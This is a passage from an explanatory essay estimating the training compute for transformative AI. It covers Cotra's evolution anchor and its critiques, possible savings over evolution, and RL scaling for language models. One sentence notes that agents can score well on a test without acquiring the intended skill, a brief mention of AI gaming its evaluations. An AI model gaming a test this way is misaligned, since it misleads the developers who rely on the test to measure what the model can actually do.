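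### Simulating the environment

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, objected that simulating every neuron in history would not be enough to rerun evolution. Neurons respond to food, weather and other animals, so the computer would have to simulate those too.

The smallest correction in the table comes from two examples of his. A computer recommended for playing Minecraft can perform about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s, and one used to simulate the Earth's atmosphere can perform about 4 × 10¹³. Running either for a billion years would add less than a hundred-billionth of Cotra's total.

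But that covers only a single Minecraft machine, shared by 10²¹ animals. If the environment got as much compute as all the nervous systems, 10²⁵ FLOP/s, the total would only double. Spread over the Earth's surface, that is about 2 × 10¹² FLOP/s for every 10-metre by 10-metre plot, or four Minecraft machines, which might be enough for a few large animals. If the same compute were divided among the worms instead, each would get 10,000 FLOP/s to simulate everything it touches, smells and eats. Giving every worm its own Minecraft machine would raise the total to 5 × 10⁴⁸ FLOP, nearly eight orders of magnitude above Cotra's figure.

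So the objection is serious only if the small creatures need a detailed world. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours trying to find the least detailed world in which intelligence could evolve, and gave up. They considered simulating only what human senses can perceive, but this would leave out microorganisms that strongly affected human evolution. A smaller planet would take less compute to simulate but would have fewer habitats and mutations.

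Jennifer Lin, who reviewed Cotra's report, adds that a rerun would need simulated bodies, because a brain affects its surroundings only through senses and limbs. She also thinks evolution searched a much wider range of designs than the neural networks of 2020 cover, including brains whose structure changes during life. She suggests estimating the size of that range and the compute an algorithm would need to search it, but gives no figure for either.

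A blogger called Meandering Moose proposes the most extreme correction, which is to simulate evolution molecule by molecule because DNA is what changes. He multiplies 10¹⁰ people by 10²⁸ atoms each, by a million for other life and the environment, and by 10¹⁶ seconds. At one FLOP per atom per second, the total is 10⁶⁰ FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt think that one FLOP per second is far too low for simulating an atom and that the factor of a million is arbitrary. They also doubt that every atom in every human mattered to the evolution of intelligence.

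Shulman and Bostrom think it unlikely that the best environment for evolving intelligence is one that copies nature as closely as possible. An artificial world could reward abstract reasoning directly and leave out most of the physics. They also considered evolving robots in the real world, which would avoid simulating physics, but robots can't run faster than real time and might take millions of years to repeat important evolutionary steps.

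However, the argument for a ceiling relies on evolution being known to work, and nobody has shown that it works in a simpler world that needs less computation. A developer who builds such a world therefore can't rely on that argument.

### A limit from energy

Ege Erdil, another forecaster, reasoned from energy instead of counting animals. All computation takes energy, so the energy available on Earth limits how much computation evolution can have performed.

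Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information takes at least k × T × ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At 3 kelvin, close to the temperature of empty space, this is about 3 × 10⁻²³ joules. The Earth's energy budget is about 4 × 10²⁴ joules a year, enough for 10⁴⁷ erasures.

Erdil then reduces this figure in four steps. The Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvin, which takes off two orders of magnitude. Each FLOP probably required 100 to 1,000 erasures, which takes off another two or three. Real physical systems work far from the limit, which takes off four or five, and most of the Earth's energy never contributed to evolution, which takes off two or three. That leaves about 10³⁶ FLOP a year, or 10⁴⁵ FLOP over a billion years. The billion-year total would be 10⁴³ FLOP with the largest reduction at every step and 10⁴⁶ with the smallest.

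Ahuja and Schmidt used people's energy efficiency instead of the physical limit. They divided the energy a human brain uses, or the energy in a person's food, by the FLOP the brain performs. Most sunlight powers no computation, so they reasoned that the average joule reaching the Earth must have produced fewer FLOP than a joule used by a person. Their best guesses are about 9 × 10³⁷ FLOP using the brain's energy and 2 × 10³⁷ using food. The corresponding upper bounds, in the table, are slightly below Cotra's figure.

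These results are hard to reconcile with the method. A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on about 20 watts performs 5 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule. At that efficiency, a billion years of the Earth's energy would yield 2 × 10⁴⁷ FLOP, about two billion times their best guess. Either the calculation assumes that only a minute share of the energy went into computing, or it omits the factor of a billion years. In the first case, the result depends almost entirely on that share, which is very hard to estimate. Their lower ceiling of 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP therefore adds little support to Cotra's estimate.

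An energy limit also doesn't answer Sempere's objection. Ahuja and Schmidt acknowledge that a computer may need more energy to simulate a process than the process itself used. Simulating evolution might therefore take more than 10⁴⁵ FLOP, even if all of evolution's own computing fits within that limit.

### Whether a rerun would succeed

Intelligent beings would find an unbroken line of ancestors from worms to themselves whether intelligence evolves on every planet like the Earth or on only one in a million. They can't tell from their own existence which is true. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect, because only the planets where intelligence evolved have observers.

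A developer who used 10⁴¹ FLOP to rerun evolution once would then have a one-in-a-million chance of success, and might need a million reruns, or 10⁴⁷ FLOP. Shulman and Bostrom consider odds as low as one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, at which the ceiling would not be a useful limit on the compute needed.

Whether the evolution of intelligence on Earth is evidence that intelligence evolves easily depends on an unsettled question in philosophy. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were picked at random from all observers. Every observer who evolved sees a planet where intelligence evolved, so seeing such a planet is no evidence that intelligence evolves easily. The self-indication assumption adds that a person's existence favours theories on which there are many observers. There should be vastly more observers if intelligence evolves easily, so this assumption favours easy evolution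 even if other evidence counts against it by a trillion trillion to one. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that some people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion about biology from almost no biological evidence.

Their reply for those who accept only the self-sampling assumption relies on convergent evolution, the independent appearance of similar traits in separate lineages. Observers are bound to find intelligence only among their own ancestors. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, which lived at least 560 million years ago, was a tiny worm-like creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved good memories, visual communication and tool use. The crow lineage separated from ours about 300 million years ago and the elephant lineage about 100 million years ago. A crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook, without training, to pull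 up a bucket of food, and crows deceive thieves to protect their food stores. Some planning and social skill therefore evolved several times.

This makes it less likely that the path from worms to clever animals took extraordinary luck, but luck could still have played a role in other ways. Nervous systems evolved only once, and the shared ancestor may have had some obscure feature that made later intelligence possible. Eyes, for example, evolved in many lineages, but all use a family of proteins inherited from a common ancestor. Octopus or crow brains may also work in a way that doesn't scale up. No other lineage has reached human-level intelligence, although humans may have prevented this by occupying the niche first.

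The timing of evolution provides some evidence about that last stretch. In *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, Erdil uses a model by the economist Robin Hanson, in which intelligence requires several "hard steps", each expected to take much longer than a planet stays habitable. On the rare planets where all of them happen in time, the gaps between steps are about equal on average, and so is the habitable time left after the last one. The Earth should stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years more, so the gaps should be about that long. The change from apes to humans took only a few million years, which is too short for a hard step. If what matters for general intelligence evolved in that period, the ceiling needs no correction for luck.

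If the hard steps came earlier, the correction depends on how many there were. The chance of completing N hard steps grows roughly as the available time to the power N. Using Hanson's figures, Erdil puts the chance for one planet at about 10⁻²⁰ in ten billion years. With ten steps, a run 100 times longer would be about 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, times more likely to succeed, so the correction is a factor of only 100. It is 10¹⁰ with two steps and 10²⁰ with one. Ahuja and Schmidt's limit of six orders of magnitude is close to the correction for three steps, the lowest number Hanson considers plausible.

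Erdil remained unsure whether this settles the matter. *We Might Not Be So Strange* (Ball, 2025) reports recent research suggesting that the supposed hard steps may have been less improbable than researchers had thought, which would make the correction smaller.

### A ceiling with conditions

Cotra assigns a 10% chance that even as much computation as evolution used would not be enough. She thought 25% was defensible, but could not see how anyone would defend 50% or more. Her view assumes that 10,000 FLOP/s is about right for a worm, that simulating the environment need not take much more compute than simulating the brains, that the Earth was not extremely lucky, and that human-designed training works at least as well as natural selection.

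Even if all this is right, 10⁴¹ FLOP is not a forecast. At 10²⁵ FLOP/s, evolution used as much compute as AlphaStar's whole training run in about a hundredth of a second, and as much as GPT-4's in about two seconds. If ability depended on compute as it did in evolution, both systems would be no more capable than the first animals with neurons, which Cotra describes as tiny and jellyfish-like.

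## How much cheaper than evolution training could be

Sight and movement evolved over hundreds of millions of years, but neural networks now recognise objects and control limbs after vastly less computation. Cotra expects, for this reason, that a transformative system would also need less compute than evolution used, but she did not estimate how much less. Ahuja and Schmidt list the inefficiency of evolutionary algorithms among their criticisms but do not quantify it. They report only that the AI researcher Marius Hobbhahn cut the weight of the evolution anchor from Cotra's 10% to 3% because of it. The possible savings therefore have to be estimated with rough arithmetic.

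### Counting fewer animals

Natural selection favours traits that leave more descendants, which for most animals has meant better camouflage or more eggs, not more intelligence. *Biological Anchors* treats the total of 10⁴¹ FLOP as an extreme upper bound for this reason. Australia's marsupials, for example, probably contributed nothing to human intelligence, and the nematodes that make up most of that total probably contributed little more.

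A narrower count would include only the species that our ancestors belonged to at each time. Suppose that this species had a billion members on average, each with a brain like a mouse's, which Cotra puts at about 10¹² FLOP/s. Over the same 10¹⁶ seconds, they would have performed:

10⁹ animals × 10¹² FLOP/s × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10³⁷ FLOP

That is four orders of magnitude below Cotra's total. The population is a guess, and a mouse's brain is too large to stand in for the brains of the earliest ancestors, which had few neurons.

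The main objection is that other species, as predators, prey and competitors, helped set the problems our ancestors had to solve. Also, no one could have predicted 500 million years ago which worm-like animals would have clever descendants. A huge number of lineages evolved at once, and a developer who had to try 10,000 of them would lose the whole saving.

Populations may also have been larger than the search needed. Cotra points out that their size depends on how many animals a habitat can support, not on what would produce intelligence with the least computation. If an ability follows a bell curve, the best of a thousand animals is about 3.2 standard deviations above the average and the best of a million is about 4.9, so a thousand times more computation increases the best animal's lead over the average by only about half. Ahuja and Schmidt quote a similar comment from John Schulman, one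 of Hilton's co-authors, that running many computations in parallel and picking one is far less useful than running a single computation for many times longer.

But this comparison leaves out some advantages of large populations. They encounter rare useful mutations sooner and are less likely to lose slightly useful ones by chance. A developer could probably reduce the population by a factor of 10 or 100 without losing much, but a much larger reduction is hard to justify.

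### What selection and gradients can learn

In a species without sex where each parent has four offspring and one survives to breed, selection picks one of four possibilities. That conveys at most two bits per generation, however large the genome is, and less if luck partly determines who survives. With a generation every 25 years, six million years would contain 240,000 generations and supply at most 480,000 bits, or 60 kilobytes, compared with the genome's 750 megabytes.

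Sexual reproduction can raise this limit considerably, because it combines useful mutations from different parents and lets selection act on many genes at once. Human evolution could therefore have accumulated more than the 60 kilobytes, but the figure still shows how little information there is in the fact that one animal bred and another didn't.

Training with gradients can extract much more information from one example than trial and error can. A backward pass calculates which way to move each parameter in a network and roughly how much that parameter matters. To get the same information by trial, a developer would have to change one parameter at a time and run the network again. For a network of 100 billion parameters, that would take 100 billion forward passes, whereas a forward and backward pass together use as much compute as three forward passes. In theory, gradients therefore reduce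 the compute needed by a factor of more than 10 billion.

Practical alternatives to gradients are much better than changing one parameter at a time. Evolution strategies, a family of algorithms loosely modelled on natural selection, make many copies of a network, each with different small random changes to all its parameters. Each copy attempts the task, and the algorithm shifts the original network towards the changes that scored well.

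Salimans, Ho and colleagues at OpenAI compared evolution strategies with a standard policy gradient method on Atari games in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017). On most games, evolution strategies needed 3 to 10 times as much experience to reach the same final score. But they used about a third of the compute for the same amount of experience, partly because they skip the backward pass. Using gradients therefore reduced total compute on those games by at most a factor of about three.

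The advantage is so small because a backward pass in RL shows how to make an action more likely, but not whether the action was good. Both RL and evolution have to learn that from rewards, which they collect by trial. Gradients have a much larger advantage when the right answer to each example is available. OpenAI reported that evolution strategies could be up to 1,000 times slower at learning to recognise the MNIST digits.

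A defensible range for this saving is therefore zero to three orders of magnitude. The low end is more relevant to an agent that gets a single reward after six months of negotiation, because a longer delay adds noise to policy gradients, as Hilton and colleagues measured, while evolution strategies score only the whole episode, whenever the rewards arrive. The saving over natural selection may be larger, because evolution strategies learn from the scores of every copy, including the bad ones, and natural selection is probably cruder.

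### Shorter generations and cleaner tests

If a one-week test could show which of two agents learns better, it would replace a 25-year generation and need about 1/1,300 as much experience.

The test could also be more accurate. Cotra notes that reproductive success was often a very noisy measure of the abilities that matter. An intelligent animal may die in a drought while a less intelligent one survives because it happens to live near water. Suppose differences in learning ability explain 1% of the variation in animals' number of offspring, but half of the variation in scores on a designed test. Detecting a given improvement with the test would then take roughly 100 times fewer agents, saving two more orders of magnitude.

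Developers can also save a copy of an agent just before a difficult moment and let it retry, whereas an early human who died from misjudging a rival learned nothing from the mistake. If a tenth of a lifetime contains useful practice in planning and dealing with others, skipping the rest would cut the compute needed by another factor of ten.

All of this depends on the developer knowing what to test. A one-week test would miss any difference in learning that takes months to appear, which was Cotra's reason for expecting long horizons. Agents can also do well on a test without acquiring the skill it was meant to measure. Baker and colleagues' hide-and-seek agents became good at their game, but their skills carried over poorly to other tasks. Survival is a noisy test, but animals can't pass it by exploiting a scoring error.

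### How much of the search to repeat

Evolution produced a brain that learns well, and each person then learns a language, a trade and an understanding of particular people from experience. On Cotra's figures, evolution used as much compute as 10¹⁷ human lifetimes at 10²⁴ FLOP each. A developer who already had a learning algorithm as good as the brain's, as Byrnes imagines, would not need to repeat any of evolution's search.

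Existing algorithms need far more experience than a person gets in a lifetime. Cotra estimates that GPT-3 trained on about 100 lifetimes of reading, OpenAI Five on 200 lifetimes of play and AlphaStar on 10,000. If 10,000 lifetimes were enough to produce an agent that learns a new job as quickly as a person does, training would take about 10²⁸ FLOP, thirteen orders of magnitude less than evolution used. But AlphaStar used that much experience to learn one game, and more experience with the same algorithm might never produce such an agent.

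The size of the genome gives another estimate of how much has to be searched for. Cotra's genome hypothesis, which assumes one parameter per byte of the genome, gives 3 × 10³³ FLOP, 7.5 orders of magnitude below the evolution anchor. She suggests that a more careful version would count only the part of the genome that affects the relevant features of brain development. If that part were 1% of the genome, her formula would cut the requirement by a further factor of about 40, to roughly 8 × 10³¹ FLOP.

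However, genome size is a poor guide to intelligence. Mice and humans have genomes of nearly the same size, and *Biological Anchors* mentions a Japanese plant whose genome is fifty times larger than ours. Alexander also objects that a compact genome is hard to search. Each candidate has to grow into a brain before anyone can evaluate it, and developers probably can't wait that long.

Cotra also notes that no one knows whether SGD could search a space of such compact designs, and that gradients may not be usable there at all. If they aren't, a developer would have to choose between searching for a few hundred million numbers without gradients and using gradients to train a network with hundreds of trillions of parameters.

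### Starting from an ape

Another possibility is to repeat only the last part of evolution. The following calculation is an illustration with round numbers, not a published estimate. It counts only the human lineage since its split from the other apes about six million years ago, with an average of 100,000 individuals alive at a time:

10⁵ individuals × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 1.9 × 10¹⁴ seconds ≈ 2 × 10³⁴ FLOP

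This is nearly seven orders of magnitude below 10⁴¹. The population is the least certain input:

| Average population | Total computation | Orders of magnitude below 10⁴¹ |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2 × 10³³ FLOP | 7.7 |
| 100,000 | 2 × 10³⁴ FLOP | 6.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP | 5.7 |

Even the last row may be too low for a generous estimate, because the last 300,000 years alone account for about 10³⁵ FLOP by the previous section's count. However, early members of the lineage had brains about a third the size of ours, so 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is somewhat too high for them. Erdil, as summarised by Ahuja and Schmidt, dates the abilities relevant to general intelligence to the last 10 million years. Using his date instead of six million years would less than double the total.

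The illustration assumes that the developer already has an agent equivalent to an ape. Apes can find their way through a forest, recognise dozens of individuals, form alliances and deceive rivals, and no one has trained an agent from scratch that can do all of this. If getting one required rerunning the earlier part of evolution, the saving would disappear, because the six million years account for only about two ten-millionths of Cotra's total.

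The AI system that training starts from also need not resemble an ape. It could be far better than any ape at language and far worse at keeping track of a rival over several months. We could then learn little from the calculation about how much more training the system needed, because evolution never started from a creature with that mix of abilities.

### What comparisons of evolved and engineered systems show

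Engineers might search more efficiently than evolution and still end up with worse designs. To estimate how much worse, Cotra used a brief survey by Paul Christiano, one of her technical advisers, of human devices and their biological counterparts. She summarises its results as a disadvantage of one to three orders of magnitude in the energy that devices use and three to five in what it takes to make them. The individual comparisons vary:

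| Device | Biological counterpart | Result for the device |
|---|---|---|
| Dialysis machine | Kidney | About 1,000 times worse in energy use |
| Artificial heart | Heart | 10 to 100 times worse in energy use |
| Camera sensor | Eye | 1,000 to 10,000 times worse at the same power |
| V100 computer chip | Brain | 10 to 100 times fewer operations per unit of energy |
| Solar panel | Plant | About 10 times better at converting sunlight |
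| Solar panel | Plant | About 10,000 times slower to repay the energy used to make it |

How much better solar panels are than plants at converting sunlight depends on what counts as the plant's output. The best solar cells turn about 39% of sunlight into electricity. Plants turn only 3% to 6% into material that people can harvest, but up to 28% into the molecules that power their own cells.

Cotra also compared AI systems with animals. According to *Biological Anchors*, she judged that DeepMind's StarCraft system used about as much compute per second as a honeybee and was about equally impressive. Alexander wrote that he had no idea what this could mean, since bees don't play StarCraft. Cotra based the factor of ten she added to the brain's FLOP/s on these two sets of comparisons.

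A handful of devices is not much evidence for a general pattern, and there is no obvious reason the disadvantage should be the same for kidneys and intelligence. AI Impacts' *Comparison of naturally evolved and engineered solutions* (2019) set out a plan for a more systematic survey but had no results yet.

In an online debate about the brain's efficiency, one side argued that the brain is close to the physical limits on computing per unit of energy. On this view, a brain-sized network would need about 1,000 graphics chips, because one chip has only about a thousandth of the necessary memory. Those chips could run about 1,000 copies of the network at human speed, each using roughly a kilowatt, about 50 times a brain's power. This side took the brain's efficiency as evidence that training could need little compute, because if the brain can't be doing much more computation than modern chips,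 a human lifetime is a reasonable guide to how much training requires.

Critics replied that electricity is a small part of the cost of computing, so developers can afford to waste it. Unlike a brain, a data centre doesn't have to run on about 20 watts. One critic thought the only kind of efficiency likely to matter was how much an agent learns from a given amount of data.

The devices in the table don't show how much search evolution needed to find its designs. A kidney's low energy use shows that the finished design is good, but not that evolution found it with little search. Engineers developed a much less efficient substitute within decades. The comparisons are therefore most relevant to the compute a network needs for each step, less relevant to how many steps it needs to learn something, and hardly relevant to how long people would take to find a good learning algorithm.

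The closest evidence on learning is that GPT-3, OpenAI Five and AlphaStar needed 100 to 10,000 lifetimes of experience, which suggests that evolution found ways of learning from limited experience that engineers had not matched. If a designed agent needed ten times the brain's compute per second and 1,000 times as much experience, its training would take 10,000 times as much compute, offsetting four orders of magnitude of any savings elsewhere.

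### What evolution had for free

Unlike evolution, a developer has to simulate the environment, and reducing the compute for the agents doesn't necessarily reduce the compute for it. If the agents and the environment each take half of the total, cutting the agents' compute a thousandfold would reduce the total by only about half. Shorter tests would reduce the compute for both, but gradients and smaller networks would mainly reduce it for the agents.

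Evolution also had no deadline, whereas a developer would need shorter generations to finish the run. A developer can run many agents in parallel, as evolution did, but each generation has to wait for the one before it. Even with unlimited chips, repeating the six million years since the split from the other apes would take 6,000 years at 1,000 times human speed. If week-long tests replaced 25-year generations, the same 240,000 generations would take about four and a half years at the same speed.

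The savings also overlap, so their orders of magnitude should not be added together. Counting only our ancestors' own species saves four orders of magnitude, gradients up to three, week-long tests three, more accurate tests two, and an ape-level starting point about seven. Adding these gives up to about nineteen, which would reduce 10⁴¹ FLOP to 10²². One human brain uses a hundred times that by the age of 32, so it would be surprising if 10²² FLOP were enough to find a learning algorithm and train an agent with it.

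Some of these savings overlap. An ape-level starting point already leaves out worms and all the other early animals, so the four orders of magnitude saved by counting fewer species must be removed, which raises the total to 10²⁶ FLOP. If gradients save only a factor of three, the most they saved on the Atari games, the total rises to about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. A one-week test of an ability that takes months to appear is also unlikely to be very accurate. Removing the two orders of magnitude for accuracy raises the total to about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

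If training doesn't start at ape level, the reduction of seven orders of magnitude no longer applies, but the four-order reduction from counting only our ancestors' species applies again. Training would then take about 3 × 10³³ FLOP, assuming that the developer knows which lineage to follow and that the environment adds little compute.

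## What changes when training starts from a language model

AI companies now usually start RL from a language model already trained on a vast amount of text. Before RL begins, such a model can read a contract, write a polite refusal and explain why a supplier short of cash might accept a lower price. It therefore has much less left to learn by trial and error than an agent that starts with no abilities or with those of an ape.

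### Why early success matters

Suppose a developer gives a model 100 attempts at a task and rewards the ones that succeed. If the model succeeds 1 time in 10, about ten attempts will be rewarded, and training can make similar behaviour more likely. If it succeeds 1 time in a million, there will almost always be no successes to reward.

| Success rate | Expected successes in 100 attempts | Chance of at least one | Average attempts per success |
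|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10 | 99.997% | 10 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 | 63% | 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.0001 | 0.01% | 1 million |

A batch of failures takes as much compute to generate as a batch of successes. In GRPO, a common algorithm for training language models, the model makes a group of attempts at the same task, and the algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If one attempt in 16 succeeds, the average is 1/16, so the success scores 15/16 above average and each failure 1/16 below. If all 16 fail or all 16 succeed, every attempt equals the average and the model learns nothing from the task. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, got better final results when they left such groups out of the calculation, and when they stopped using problems that the model solved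 at least 90% of the time.

In the earlier example of a negotiation with 20 independent decisions, suppose pretraining raises the share of decisions the agent gets right from 50% to 90%. That alone cuts the number of attempts needed per success by a factor of more than 100,000.

But a longer task requires a better starting model. If any mistake meant failure, an agent with a 99% chance of getting each of 200 such decisions right would succeed only 13% of the time. This exaggerates the difficulty, because a negotiator can often repair a mistake. Still, a model good enough to start learning a one-day task by trial and error may not be good enough to start learning a six-month one.

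### New abilities or better use of old ones

If RL only strengthens what a model can already do, pretraining also limits what RL can achieve. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined this in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* by training two open models, Qwen3 (14 billion parameters) and Gemma 3 (12 billion), on 48,000 mathematics problems. Before and after training, they measured how many test problems each model solved in one attempt and how many it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts.

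The most common result was that the trained models solved more problems in one attempt but fewer in 1,024, especially in mathematics. Training had made them more reliable on some problems but unable to solve others that they had previously solved within 1,024 attempts. The result was different on BoxNet, a reasoning task at which the original models rarely succeeded. Qwen's success rate in one attempt rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the share of problems it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%.

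The researchers also compared the methods Qwen used on 240 questions, with 16 answers to each question before training and 16 after. The average number of different methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. However, 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a method that appeared in none of the original model's 16 answers to that question. RL may not have created these methods, because a method that the original model uses 1 time in 100 would be missing from 16 answers about 85% of the time.

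Cheng and colleagues describe answering a problem as choosing a strategy and then carrying it out. In their mathematical model, RL can increase the number of problems solved just by making rare but valid strategies more common. It can also suppress strategies that other tasks require. After the same mathematics training, Qwen and Gemma changed in opposite directions on many tasks outside mathematics. A developer therefore can't assume that RL on mathematics will make a model a better negotiator.

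This kind of training takes little compute. The RL run had 200 updates, each based on 16 answers to each of 512 problems, for a total of 1.6 million answers. Even if every answer had reached the limit of 16,384 tokens, the run would have used about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP for Qwen, at 8 FLOP per parameter per token. That is less than a six-thousandth of the estimated compute for GPT-4.

### The compute for each task

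Tasks that require an agent to use a computer over many steps take much more compute per attempt. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, reported that attempts at the hardest RL tasks averaged around 100,000 tokens, and expected this to reach 500,000 within a year. Their company, Mechanize, sells RL tasks, so it benefits if AI companies spend more on them. They assumed 64 attempts per task, as in the training of the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. For a network with 100 billion parameters, the compute per task would be:

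5 × 10⁵ tokens × 64 attempts × 10¹¹ parameters × 8 FLOP ≈ 2.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

Training on 100,000 such tasks would take 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about an eighth of GPT-4's estimated total. This calculation leaves out the operations that compare each token with earlier ones, which become significant in long transcripts.

Erdil and colleagues priced the compute at $15 per million tokens, the rate xAI was charging for Grok 4. At that rate, each attempt costs $7.50 and each task costs $480. If developers use a task in five training runs, its compute costs $2,400 in total.

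Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025) gives a lower estimate of $10 to $1,000 for a hard software task, based on 100 to 1,000 attempts at $0.10 to $1 each. A commenter called jsd pointed out that the higher estimate uses roughly the same number of attempts, 320 (64 in each of five runs). The estimates differ in the cost of each attempt. The price charged to customers probably overstates what an AI company pays for its own compute, and many training tasks need far fewer than 500,000 tokens, though jsd noted that hard software tasks often take millions.

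Another reader of the Redwood Research post thought its estimate was 10 to 100 times too low. This reader expected about 100 updates with 100 attempts each. Those 10,000 attempts would cost $1,000 to $10,000 at Redwood's price per attempt. With 10,000 attempts at each of the 100,000 tasks above, training would take 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 20 times as much as GPT-4's training.

However, a batch usually mixes attempts at many tasks, so the number of attempts per task can be much lower than the total for the run. Cheng and colleagues' mathematics run had 1.6 million answers to 48,000 problems, or only about 34 per problem. The reader's figure is more plausible for a task at which the model rarely succeeds at first.

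Building the tasks also costs money. Redwood Research calculates that $1 billion would pay for a million tasks at $1,000 each, or 100,000 at $10,000 each. Erdil and colleagues argue that AI companies should spend roughly as much on building a task as on the compute to train on it, because a poor task wastes the compute. A realistic supply negotiation would need two companies' accounts, a changing market and a way to score the contract, so it would probably be one of the more expensive tasks to build.

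Redwood Research doubts that better tasks will suddenly speed up AI progress. It argues that steady improvements in tasks contributed to past progress, and that similar improvements will be needed just to continue the trend.

### How far more RL raises performance

Khatri and colleagues studied how a model improves with more RL. They mostly trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on mathematics problems, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total. The longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours. If each GPU had sustained 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which is probably an overestimate for RL, that run would have used 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP.

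The share of problems solved followed an S-shaped curve:

R − R₀ = (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the success rate after RL compute C, and R₀ is the starting success rate. A is the ceiling that the success rate approaches, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. In one set of experiments, B was about 2 for the best method. With that value, the model makes 80% of its possible gain by twice C_mid, 94% by four times and 99% by ten times. Beyond that, more compute hardly helps unless the developer changes something else.

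A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the longest run closely predicted the results of the next 50,000. This makes RL on mathematics much more predictable than RL on the game Craftax. But Cheng and colleagues found that the accuracy of similar curves varied with the training problems and the subject of the test.

The ceiling also depends on the method. Calculating the network's final layer with higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but raised the ceiling.

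A better starting model also helped. Llama 4 Scout, a much larger model from Meta, surpassed the smaller model's results with a sixth of the RL compute the smaller model used. Developers can therefore shift some of the compute needed for a skill from RL to pretraining, where it can serve many skills.

These experiments used problems whose answers a computer can check, and the model got no response from anyone while it worked. Khatri and colleagues left multi-turn RL to future work, so their curves may not apply to negotiation.

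### Ord's case for steeply diminishing returns

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argues that RL on language models will soon become too expensive to scale much further. His main evidence is a pair of charts, published by OpenAI, that show o1's scores on AIME, a mathematics competition. o1 was OpenAI's first reasoning model, which writes out its reasoning at length before it answers.

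When o1 used 100 times as much inference compute, the compute for answering questions after training, its score rose from about 20% to 80%. When OpenAI used 100 times as much compute for RL, the score rose only from about 33% to 66%. Each tenfold increase in RL compute added about half as many percentage points, so the same gain requires twice as many tenfold increases. Ord concludes that going from 20% to 80% takes about 10,000 times as much RL compute.

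In a later OpenAI chart covering o1 and its successor, o3, the score rose from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute. Ord also found that o3 could match o1 with about a third as many tokens. Since o3 had about ten times as much RL, he infers that using ten times as much RL improves performance about as much as using three times as much inference. GPT-5 had a similar advantage over o3, but this is weaker evidence because Ord doesn't know how much RL GPT-5 received.

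Ord then uses two earlier estimates, one of them by Jones, that 100 times more training compute improves a model about as much as 1,000 times more inference. If RL takes twice as many orders of magnitude as inference, the same improvement would take a million times more RL. He equates this improvement with a jump of one GPT generation, such as from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

At first, RL improved models with little added compute because developers used so little of it. DeepSeek's R1-Zero model used only 3.75% as much compute for RL as for pretraining, according to Khatri and colleagues. If RL compute rises from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute, total training compute rises by only 9%. But once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, as a chart from xAI suggested for Grok 4, another tenfold increase in RL makes the total 5.5 times larger. In November 2025, Ord expected that using 10 to 100 times more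 RL would bring one or two more jumps in reasoning ability, and that gains requiring little added compute would then end.

The factor of 10,000 is based on limited data from one company, and the RL curves cover only a mathematics competition. Taken literally, the rise from 33% to 66% implies a factor of about 4,000, and the longer o3 chart implies about 7,000. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that the data on RL scaling are thin and that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls fast. Experiments by Khatri and colleagues show that a better method or starting model can change the curve.

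Better methods don't remove the problem, though. If a negotiating agent improved with compute at the rate in Ord's charts, and 10²⁵ FLOP of RL brought it to a 20% success rate, reaching 80% would take about 10²⁹ FLOP. That is far less than Cotra's long-horizon median, but still 5,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4. If the agent's ceiling were below 80%, no amount of the same training would be enough.

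### Longer episodes

*Elastic Horizon* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) measured how language-model agents learn when they are allowed more steps per attempt. The agents were trained in AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday apps for things like shopping, payments and email. A task may require several apps, and the agent gets a reward only if it completes the task.

They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with limits of 10 to 80 steps. The model solved about 17% of tasks at least once in eight attempts with a limit of 10 steps, and 60% with a limit of 30. Raising the limit from 30 to 60 did not clearly improve performance, but the compute per update kept growing. On a second test, of calling software functions, performance levelled off from about 20 steps.

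The training method automatically adjusts the limit on steps per attempt. It takes the number of steps that 90% of recent successful attempts stayed within, adds 10, and gradually moves the limit towards the result. The 7-billion-parameter model's success rate on AppWorld rose from 2% before training to 39%, compared with 31% when the limit was always 50 steps. For a 14-billion-parameter model, the rate rose from 18% to 78%, compared with 66% with the fixed limit.

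The smaller model processed about 85 million tokens before reaching its best result, or roughly 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP by the usual estimate. Its training run took 320 device-hours, which implies that each chip averaged only about 4 × 10¹² FLOP/s, a tiny fraction of what a modern AI chip can do. The token count may leave out some of the work, and chips can sit idle while an agent waits for its environment, so training an agent can take much more chip time than one would estimate from its FLOP total.

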